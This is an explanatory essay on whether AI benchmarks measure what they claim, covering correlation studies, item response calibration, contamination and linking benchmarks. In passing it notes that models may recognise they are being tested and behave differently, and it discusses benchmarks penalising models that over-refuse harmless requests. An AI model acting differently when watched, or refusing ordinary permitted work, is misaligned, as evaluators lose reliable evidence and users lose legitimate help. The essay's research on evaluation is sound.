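*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set out the classic way to make such comparisons. It treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A pupil's score on a self-esteem questionnaire depends partly on self-esteem and partly on how the pupil responds to questionnaires, and a single test can't separate the two. Separating them takes at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

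The table uses correlations from their invented example, with labels from Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Self-disclosure is a pupil's willingness to talk about personal matters. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Self-esteem, questionnaire | Self-disclosure, questionnaire | Self-esteem, teacher's rating | Self-disclosure, teacher's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, questionnaire | (0.89) | | | |
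| Self-disclosure, questionnaire | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Self-esteem, teacher's rating | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Self-disclosure, teacher's rating | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The two measures of self-esteem correlate at 0.57, and so do the two measures of self-disclosure, which is convergent evidence. Both correlations are well above 0.22, the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. They should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured in the same way. That correlation is 0.51 for the questionnaires, which narrowly meets the condition, but 0.68 for the teachers' ratings, which doesn't, perhaps because teachers who think well of a pupil give high ratings for everything. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check.

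A test can also fail because it agrees too closely with tests of something else. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence, with parts on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising states of mind. In figures reproduced by Campbell and Fiske, these three parts correlated on average at only 0.28 with one another, but at 0.36 with three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. There was little evidence that the test measured the separate ability it was named after.

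### Fifty-six benchmarks, fifty-three models

Nobody has built a set of AI benchmarks that tests every ability in every format, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to existing benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and labelled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning or bias, based mainly on its makers' description. Then they correlated the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks to see whether those with the same label agreed more closely than those with different labels.

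They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis, four because they were saturated and four because they mostly measured whether models followed the required answer format. On bAbI, for example, the instructions were to answer in a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48, the rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as closely as those from two benchmarks of the same kind. Summarisation was the only one of the four capability labels whose benchmarks formed a distinct group.

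Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them with two versions of the Rasch model. One version gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The more AUC rises with separate abilities, the less the two benchmarks have in common.

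| Pair of benchmarks | Average rise in AUC with separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both safety, with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning benchmarks have at least as much in common with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Knowledge benchmarks, however, have more in common with one another than with reasoning benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the two concepts can't be told apart. The reasoning label is the weaker of the two. It covers school mathematics, law-school admission puzzles, filling gaps in data tables and choosing sensible endings for sentences, so unsurprisingly these benchmarks have little in common beyond what they share with tests of knowledge.

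The test conditions may also have made the gap between reasoning and knowledge less clear. Desai and colleagues initially limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), so most models had no room to write out their reasoning.

Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less than capability benchmarks did. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues argue that some safety concepts may have several parts, so low agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad. They compare such concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. If bias is like that, two sound bias benchmarks could rank models quite differently, but a good result on one would not be evidence that a model is unbiased in other ways.

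Results on refusal and over-refusal are harder to interpret. Refusal benchmarks reward models for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise them for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues count this as a success in distinguishing two concepts, but a single tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous would produce the same pattern. The 0.062 in the table can't show which explanation is right, because a statistical model with one shared ability can't describe two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. Developers still need both kinds of benchmark, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusal.

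### Format and a mislabelled bias test

Desai and colleagues then tested whether a benchmark's scoring method matters more than the concept it is meant to measure. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers judged by another AI model. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept only 0.138. When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient disappeared.

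These figures probably overstate the effect of format, because format and subject overlap heavily in this sample. AI judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so any two benchmarks that share AI judging both test refusal. Most other pairs with a common format are capability benchmarks, whose rankings tend to agree regardless of format. The most informative evidence comes from a single benchmark, the only refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions. Its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks.

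The bias benchmarks provide better evidence that design matters, because several of them test for both gender and racial bias. Models' rankings for gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than their rankings for gender on two different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias as such, their gender rankings should be similar. Training models to avoid both kinds of bias could explain some of the agreement between gender and race, but it doesn't explain why the gender rankings differ between benchmarks.

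BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, has much the same problem as the old social intelligence test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just be bad at noticing missing information. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy, often as the only measure of bias in their announcements of new models. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

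The other bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so they are a weak standard of comparison. Because reasoning and knowledge rankings are so alike, BBQ accuracy may also reflect general ability more than reasoning in particular. Either way, a developer can't use a rise in BBQ accuracy alone to show that a new model is less biased. The method can also support a benchmark's original label. When Desai and colleagues applied it to an over-refusal benchmark, that label fitted far better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

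In a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, models predict from details such as age, education, race and gender whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They score worse if their predictions differ between groups, so a model with more knowledge of real inequality could look less fair. The test's rankings of models correlated more strongly with rankings from knowledge benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, a difference of 0.14 in the correlation.

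When Desai and colleagues split their sample into older and newer models at October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21). They have published all the answers, so the maker of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

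### What a general factor might be

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate specific abilities from general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Factor analysis represents such a common influence as a general factor, but this factor only summarizes correlations, which could have several different causes.

The simplest explanation is that models really have one broad ability that they use for everything. Another is that the sample mixes weak and strong models. Suppose a model's scores on two tests are s + u and s + w, where s is the effect of its size, and u and w are unrelated abilities with a variance of 1. If V is the variance of s, the correlation between the two scores is

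V/(V + 1).

In a sample of models ranging from tiny to huge, V might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models of the same size, both V and the correlation are 0. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would correlate among children aged 5 to 15, because older children know more words and run faster.

In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate model size from ability, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a model's number of parameters. Size, measured this way, therefore explains only some of the correlation. But the number of parameters is a crude measure because it leaves out the amount and quality of the training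 data.

In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the 19 sets. Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor largely reflected size.

In one of Kearns's own comparisons, a model with the S-shaped curve but no adjustment for size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the curve, not the adjustment for size, broke up the dominant factor. The new model also predicted scores on left-out puzzle sets better on average than an existing method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Kearns's work is better evidence that the number of factors depends on the statistical method than that the general factor is an illusion.

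A shared format could also create a general factor, if some models are simply better at handling multiple-choice questions. Kearns can't rule this out, because all the puzzles are multiple choice. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of six benchmarks from the same public leaderboard, including mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. It compared several possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models. The first measure in the table shows how badly a structure fits the correlations between items (lower is better), and the second shows how well it predicts answers left out of the analysis (higher is better).

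| Assumed structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The last structure does best overall. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b),

where g is general ability, sₖ is the ability specific to benchmark k, a₀ and aₖ are how strongly the item depends on each, and b sets its difficulty. A general factor therefore appears even when the benchmarks differ in format, which makes format an unlikely explanation for all of it.

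General ability increased with model size more than the specific abilities did. A model with ten times as many parameters had a general ability about 1.05 units higher. Its specific ability for MMLU-Pro was 0.52 higher, and the other five specific abilities differed by no more than 0.13 in either direction. Larger models therefore do better on GPQA, for example, almost entirely because of their higher general ability.

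Training to follow instructions had a more selective effect. Models trained this way scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark and 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a benchmark of "soft" reasoning. A change in a single ability couldn't produce both results. However, the MuSR estimate was much less stable, and developers who use this training may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't account for.

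The general factor is probably due largely to scale and training, but it doesn't show that models have only one ability. Two distinct abilities can both improve when developers build a bigger model. To separate them, researchers need models that are strong in one and weak in the other, which developers have little commercial reason to make. Until researchers separate the two abilities, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is good evidence that a model is generally strong, but much weaker evidence that it is good at reasoning in particular.

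What a benchmark measures also matters to people who only want a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability instead of by the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. The leaderboard can be used to identify a group of strong models, but which of them ranks first depends on what the ranking is meant to measure.

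### Which items go together

Hardy and colleagues also assigned items to benchmarks at random and repeated their analysis. The more flexible structures still fitted well, so benchmark names are only a partial guide to which items belong together. Sometimes the real grouping is unrelated to the ability a benchmark is meant to measure.

One part of bAbI is meant to test basic deduction. Models read statements such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then say what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a factor analysis that grouped the items largely by their correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. A third group contained nearly all the items with the answer "mouse" or "cat". Deducing that someone fears wolves takes the same steps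 as deducing that someone fears sheep, so models evidently differed in which animals they tended to name. Some may have favoured wolves because people usually fear them. The total score therefore reflects these tendencies as well as deduction.

The same paper's analysis of MMLU-Pro is more favourable to the benchmark. It found four main factors that cut across school subjects, so two physics questions could belong to different factors. The researchers named them multi-step quantitative modelling, recall with simple reasoning, conceptual understanding, and judgement about cases. They checked these names against GPQA and a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems. As they had expected, the modelling items correlated with both, while the items on judging cases correlated more with GPQA. The recall and conceptual items correlated less with either.

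This pattern fits the aim of MMLU-Pro, which was designed to demand more reasoning than MMLU. It also suggests that recall and reasoning can separate within a benchmark even when whole benchmarks labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" don't. The factors' names deserve some caution, though, because GPT-5 proposed them after reading the 100 items most strongly tied to each factor, and the researchers then revised its proposals by hand.

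### How models reach their answers

Correlations can't show whether a model got an item right for the right reason. To test this, researchers change questions in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands them. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores considerably. The names don't affect the arithmetic, so scores that change with them must partly reflect something other than arithmetic ability.

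Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, did this with medical multiple-choice questions, using eight models and four benchmarks (five in the later journal version). For the five larger models, they drew 100 questions that all five had originally answered correctly, and they chose a separate set for the three small ones. Then they altered the questions in three ways:

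- they shuffled the answer options;
- they rephrased the question so that the model had to identify what was true or false;
- they removed the correct option, so that the right response was "none of the above".

Shuffling made little difference to most of the larger models but a lot to the small ones, which often seemed to have memorised an answer without connecting it to the options. The small models held up better when the question was about what was true or false. Wen and colleagues infer that these models had much of the medical knowledge but used a shortcut on questions in the familiar format. A low score on shuffled questions would therefore understate such a model's knowledge, while its original score overstates how well it uses that knowledge.

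Every model had trouble when the correct option was removed. Many picked a wrong option even when "none of the above" was on the list. When the possibility that no option was correct appeared only in the instructions, most models responded correctly less than 40% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a medical adviser, because patients don't arrive with a list of diagnoses that is sure to include the right one.

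The altered questions may have caused some of these failures. A similar study led by Suhana Bedi replaced the correct answers to 100 medical questions with "none of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinical expert then confirmed that this was the only correct choice for just 68 of them. In the rest, another option may have been defensible. Wen and colleagues chose alterations that software can make automatically, so their questions could have the same problem.

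They also did not give the altered questions to doctors. They expect people would cope well with most of the changes, but concede that exam technique could mislead people too if "none of the above" appeared beside the correct answer. The eight models, which include OpenAI's o1 and versions of Llama 3, are now far behind the best ones, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

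Wen and colleagues suggest asking each question in several forms and basing the score on all the answers. On a question with four options, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of answering one version correctly, but about a 1.6% chance of answering three independent versions correctly. A model that relies on the position or wording of an answer would also lose marks. The method would not help with BBQ, because a model that reasons well could answer every version of the question about Maria and John correctly, whatever its biases.

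## Whether calibration lasts as models change and see the questions

An item's difficulty and discrimination are estimates based on the answers of particular test-takers at a particular time. The College Board can use these estimates for later SAT students because four conditions roughly hold: many students answer each new item, they work independently, next year's students are much like this year's, and few have seen the item before. Benchmark makers can't assume that any of these conditions hold for AI models.

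### How many models are enough

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answers to items whose true properties they knew, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered those properties. They ran 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Classical methods sometimes couldn't handle benchmarks with very many items. The methods that could gave unreliable item statistics and rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed. Real samples often have such distributions, for example with one cluster of weak models and another of strong ones.

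The number of models needed to calibrate items depends on the benchmark and the purpose. In *Growing Pains* (2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues used calibrated items to predict models' full scores. On a collection of six benchmarks, predictions were unstable with 25 calibration models and became reliable with about 100. On MMLU, 25 models were enough for reliable predictions.

Even 72 models may be too few to judge a single item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* resampled models' answers to 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and found that, with 72 models, the standard error of an item's discrimination averaged 0.069. An item measured at 0.20, the SAT's cut-off, could therefore have a true discrimination as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.34.

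### Models that resemble one another

Many of the models in a sample share a developer, an earlier model or much of their training data, so 50 models provide less information than 50 independent test-takers. A standard formula gives the loss for a panel of models that vote on answers. If the errors of k models have an average correlation r, the panel is worth

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent voters. With r = 0.45, nine models are worth about 2.0 voters and 32 models about 2.1, so adding more models barely helps. Measured values are similar. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrived at the number in its title with models from seven families, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found between 2.0 and 2.2 for a panel of 32. Both used questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images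 were worth 2.5 to 3.6 voters, and that models from the same family tended to make similar errors.

These figures overstate the problem for calibration. Errors correlate partly because some items are hard for everyone. Unrelated students' errors would correlate for the same reason, and calibration is meant to measure these differences in difficulty. Correlated errors harm calibration only to the extent that item difficulty and general ability don't explain the correlation.

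A more relevant test is to remove one developer's models and see how much the item statistics change. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* did this with 122 models from 17 developers. The new estimates' correlations with those from the full sample averaged 0.999 for difficulty and 0.997 for discrimination. Even without the 27 Qwen models, the largest group, the correlations were 0.995 and 0.990.

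Such high correlations are partly automatic, because the two samples being compared always share at least 95 models. The paper's standard errors are more informative. If all 122 models are independent, resampling them individually implies a standard error of about 0.040 for an item's share of correct answers. Leaving out whole developers gives 0.072. This makes the variance about 3.2 times as large, so the 122 models are worth roughly 38 independent ones for estimating difficulty. The paper offers its standard errors only as descriptive summaries, so 38 is a rough figure, but it is well above two.

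Certain items may also be easier for models from one family than for equally able models from other families, which is a form of DIF. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for such items in five benchmarks, using the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They divided the models into two groups with no owners in common. They used one group to identify the half of the items with the least DIF between families, then ranked the other group on those items alone. For comparison, they also ranked that second group on random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The table covers pairs of models from different families that were within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

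| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order, items least dependent on family | Pairs that changed order, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Among all pairs from different families, close or not, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. No family gained on every benchmark. On the first four benchmarks, close pairs within a family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than with random items, so family membership explains only part of the effect. Someone who calibrates items mainly on one family can therefore still rank clearly different models, but shouldn't use the results to separate near-tied models from different families.

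### Stronger models and changing items

New models are usually stronger than the ones used for calibration. The Rasch model allows for this because it separates ability from item difficulty. But calibration gives little information about the difficulty of items that every earlier model failed. Two such items may look equally hard, then prove to differ widely in difficulty once some models can solve one of them.

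Items can also change in difficulty relative to one another, which psychometricians call parameter drift. An item becomes easier if developers start training models on similar problems. It can become harder if its answer key goes out of date. For example, a newer model that names the current prime minister is marked wrong if the key still names a former one.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that some item statistics depend heavily on which models an analyst uses. They ordered six models from weakest to strongest on each benchmark and collected 20 answers from each model to each item. They flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would readily explain. They repeated this with three sets of models: Qwen3, the older Qwen2.5, and a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models.

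| Benchmark | Items flagged, Qwen3 | Items flagged, Qwen2.5 | Items flagged, mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

GPQA always has the most flagged items, but GSM8K has seven times as many with the mixed models as with Qwen2.5. The questions and answer keys were the same, so faulty items can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the mixed models have different strengths, so no single order from weakest to strongest fits all the items. With only six models in a set, one unusual model could also cause many of the flags.

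Hu and colleagues also used one set of models to choose 100-item versions of each benchmark, then tried those versions on another set. Their results for Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3, are a small test of whether calibration lasts. On MMLU, items chosen with Qwen2.5 ranked the Qwen3 models almost exactly as the full benchmark did (Kendall's tau of at least 0.99). On MATH, tau was only 0.75, compared with 1.00 for items chosen with Qwen3 itself.

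The results from 122 models are more reassuring, probably because the peculiarities of individual models average out in a large and varied sample. But all the samples in that analysis came from one pool, so it shows that item statistics don't depend much on any one developer, but not whether they will hold for models two years later.

### Items that models have already seen

Contamination corresponds to what examination bodies call item exposure. The College Board limits how many test-takers see an SAT item, whereas a benchmark maker normally gives every item to every model. Once an item is public, it can also enter the training data of every later model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, from a textbook on measuring AI, calls contamination rational behaviour for a developer whose market value depends on its leaderboard position.

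Suppose a benchmark has 100 Rasch items of difficulty 1. A model of ability 0 should get about 27% of them right. If it has memorised the answers to 30, its expected score is about 49%, and an analyst who used the old calibration would estimate its ability at 0.95. If the benchmark had more items and the model had memorised the same share of them, the standard error would be smaller but the estimate would be just as wrong.

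Psychometricians have methods for detecting such "item preknowledge", and Zhuang and colleagues cite one for adaptive tests. The basic idea is to compare a test-taker's results on items that may have leaked with results on items that almost certainly haven't. This comparison doesn't work if every item has leaked to the same extent.

Examination bodies mostly try to prevent exposure, and benchmark makers have versions of the same precautions.

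| Examinations | Benchmarks | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pool of items | Private test set | Testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer's servers |
| Limit on how many people see an item | Access for registered researchers only | Every model tested still receives the items |
| Retirement of old items, new forms | Dated questions, written after a model's training ended | New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones |
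| Publication of some items after use | Staged release after a fixed delay | Released items are unsafe for testing later models |

A private test set protects against accidental contamination, since nobody can scrape it from the web. It protects less well against a developer that has a copy. OpenAI, for example, has most of the FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Dated questions don't depend on anyone's honesty, but evaluators have to keep replacing them and calibrate each new batch before comparing its scores with older ones.

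Some researchers try to shorten that step by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) starts from a Rasch calibration of existing questions. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) describes this work as combining the Rasch model with numerical representations of the text, and attempts the harder task of predicting results on kinds of question that the statistical model wasn't fitted to. The College Board similarly assigns a template's statistics to items it hasn't piloted. The predictions for AI benchmarks are riskier because they cover more than near-identical items and rely on older models' answers, but they are a reasonable first guess until newer models have tried the questions.

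Fresh questions can also show how much contamination has raised a score, but only if the analyst allows for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model trained before a benchmark came out scores 60% on the original questions and 55% on fresh ones. It can't have memorised either set, so the fresh questions are probably a little harder. A newer model scores 80% on the original questions and 68% on the fresh ones. On the Rasch scale, the same increase in difficulty would lower its score from 80% to about 76.5%. The remaining 8.5 points or so of its 12-point drop could be due to contamination.

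The rebuilt ImageNet test by Recht and colleagues shows why the allowance matters, since their selection of images could account for most of the fall in accuracy. Language models are at greater risk of contamination than those image classifiers, because developers train them on text from the public web, which also contains benchmark questions and answers.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

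A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models even if its questions never leak. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, but some stay in use after that. By 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, could no longer separate several versions of GPT, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that researchers still used it widely after 2024.

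When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, nobody can compare old and new models directly unless some models have taken both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses these shared models to put 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is an item response curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

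| Model's ECI | Expected score, WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 10-point gain in ECI therefore adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who compared the raw gains would think the model had improved much more on ARC-AGI.

A simplified example shows how the linking works. An old model has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 90%. A new model has taken only a hard one and scored 60%. A third model has taken both and scored 80% and 30%. If both slopes are 0.1, a score p puts a model

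ln(p/(1 − p))/0.1

points above the benchmark's difficulty. The shared model is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark and 8.5 below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 22.3 points harder (allowing for rounding). The old model is 22.0 points above the easy benchmark. The new model is 4.1 above the hard one, which puts it 26.4 above the easy one. It is therefore ahead by 4.4 points, despite its lower score.

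Suppose the shared model had memorised part of the easy benchmark and would otherwise have scored 60% on it. The hard benchmark would then be only 12.5 points harder, and the old model would be 5.4 points ahead of the new one. Contamination of the shared model alone can therefore put the other two models in the wrong order.

With many shared models, one contaminated score matters much less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. But if most models have seen an old public benchmark, their errors bias the link in the same direction. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimised for particular benchmarks.

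Results listed under the same model name can also come from different systems. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Coding models also work inside a scaffold, the software that lets them edit files and run programs, and some of the results that Ho and colleagues collected came from different scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) compared the effects of the model and the scaffold on two coding leaderboards, using only the models and scaffolds that appeared in several combinations. The model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 5% to 14%. Differences between scaffolds are therefore unlikely to invalidate a link between benchmarks, but they could easily change the order of models with similar ability.

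Linking different benchmarks is looser than equating forms of the SAT. SAT forms follow the same specifications, so a score should mean the same whichever form a student took and whichever group the student belongs to. The benchmarks in the index test different things, from mathematics to interpreting images, and Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't fully describe what models can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. SWE-bench Verified would therefore look easier relative to GeoBench if the two were linked using only Claude models than if they were linked using only Gemini models.

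The scale can also move, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds results. A model's ECI may therefore shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Ho and colleagues expect the difficulty of the newest benchmarks to be somewhat overestimated, because few models do well on them yet. The index is useful for following progress over several years, but less so for deciding which of two leading models is better.

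Habba and colleagues propose a method that is closer to examination practice, because it links benchmarks through items as well as models. They calibrate a first benchmark and choose up to a few hundred representative items as anchors. When they add another benchmark, they keep the anchors' statistics fixed and estimate those of the new items on the same scale. A new model then has to answer only the anchors. With 100 anchors per benchmark, predicted scores were within two to three percentage points of the full results on average. Randomly chosen items ranked models almost as well on the six-benchmark collection, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.94, though the gap was larger with 25 items (0.82 against 0.88).

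Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing benchmarks in random order. Real anchors would be used to test stronger models and would be exposed for years. A developer that trained on them could raise its model's predicted score on the whole collection. Anyone who relied on fixed anchors would have to keep them secret and check them for drift, as the College Board does with its items, because one leak would distort every later comparison.

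## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

Secret anchor questions and fresh questions can keep scores comparable from year to year. A hospital would still need results from outside the test to find out whether models with higher scores give patients better advice.

Such results are useful under all three views. Psychometricians call them evidence of criterion validity, and the College Board collects them when it compares SAT scores with college grades. Anyone who builds a separate validity case for each claim needs them for the extrapolation step, as in the example of the medical licensing questions. Someone who only wants to rank models can check whether the models rank in the same order on the benchmark and at work. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers now study much of what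 Cronbach and Meehl called concurrent validity, but call it "external validity".

Higher scores may not mean better results outside the test. In clinical trials, a biomarker can improve while patients get worse. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compares this with sales chatbots. Developers try to raise the chatbots' quality ratings, but little research has examined whether higher ratings go with more sales.

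### What a good study needs

Researchers should choose the outcome before they see the results. If they try ten independent outcomes that have nothing to do with the benchmark, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of significance.

Studies that correlate benchmark scores with outcomes also need enough models to estimate the correlation precisely. If the correlation is 0.5 across seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.91. With 23 models, it runs from about 0.11 to 0.76.

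Finally, they should compare the benchmark with simpler predictors, such as a model's size or overall capability. If b is the benchmark score, o the outcome and g general capability, the correlation that remains after allowing for general capability is

(r_bo − r_bg r_og)/√((1 − r_bg²)(1 − r_og²)).

Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, and general capability correlates at 0.8 with the benchmark and at 0.7 with the outcome. The correlation between the benchmark and the outcome falls to 0.09 after controlling for general capability, so a buyer could have made nearly the same prediction from any good general benchmark.

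Gevers and Daelemans (2026) come close to this design in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and three control benchmarks, which covered grammar, mathematics and science. The models also did eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. Gevers and Daelemans then fitted a statistical model to five families and used it to predict the sixth family's results, first from size and the control benchmarks alone, then with the common-sense scores added.

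The common-sense scores greatly improved prediction on two tasks. R² rose from −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for judging whether physical events are plausible. (An R² of 1 is perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average every time.) For sarcasm and one other social task, R² stayed below zero. Benchmarks of social reasoning did not reliably predict social tasks better than the other benchmarks did.

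A buyer who chose a model by these benchmarks would often have chosen badly. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places out of 23, compared with about 7.7 for two unrelated rankings.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, in which other researchers had removed or reworded items. None predicted the tasks reliably better than the original. The paraphrased version of WinoGrande was much worse, correlating at only 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original. Repairing items may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't necessarily improve prediction.

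However, the eight tasks are themselves short tests rather than results of real work. One has only 31 items, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and no benchmark could predict such noisy scores well.

### Licensing questions and hospital records

Medicine has better outcomes to compare with, because hospitals record what happens to patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. Examiners refined those exams over decades by observing how people performed. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025), a doctor who does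 well in an exam will probably do well at medical tasks that weren't in it, but a model may not. Alaa and colleagues therefore want researchers to check medical benchmarks against clinical data before using them to judge models.

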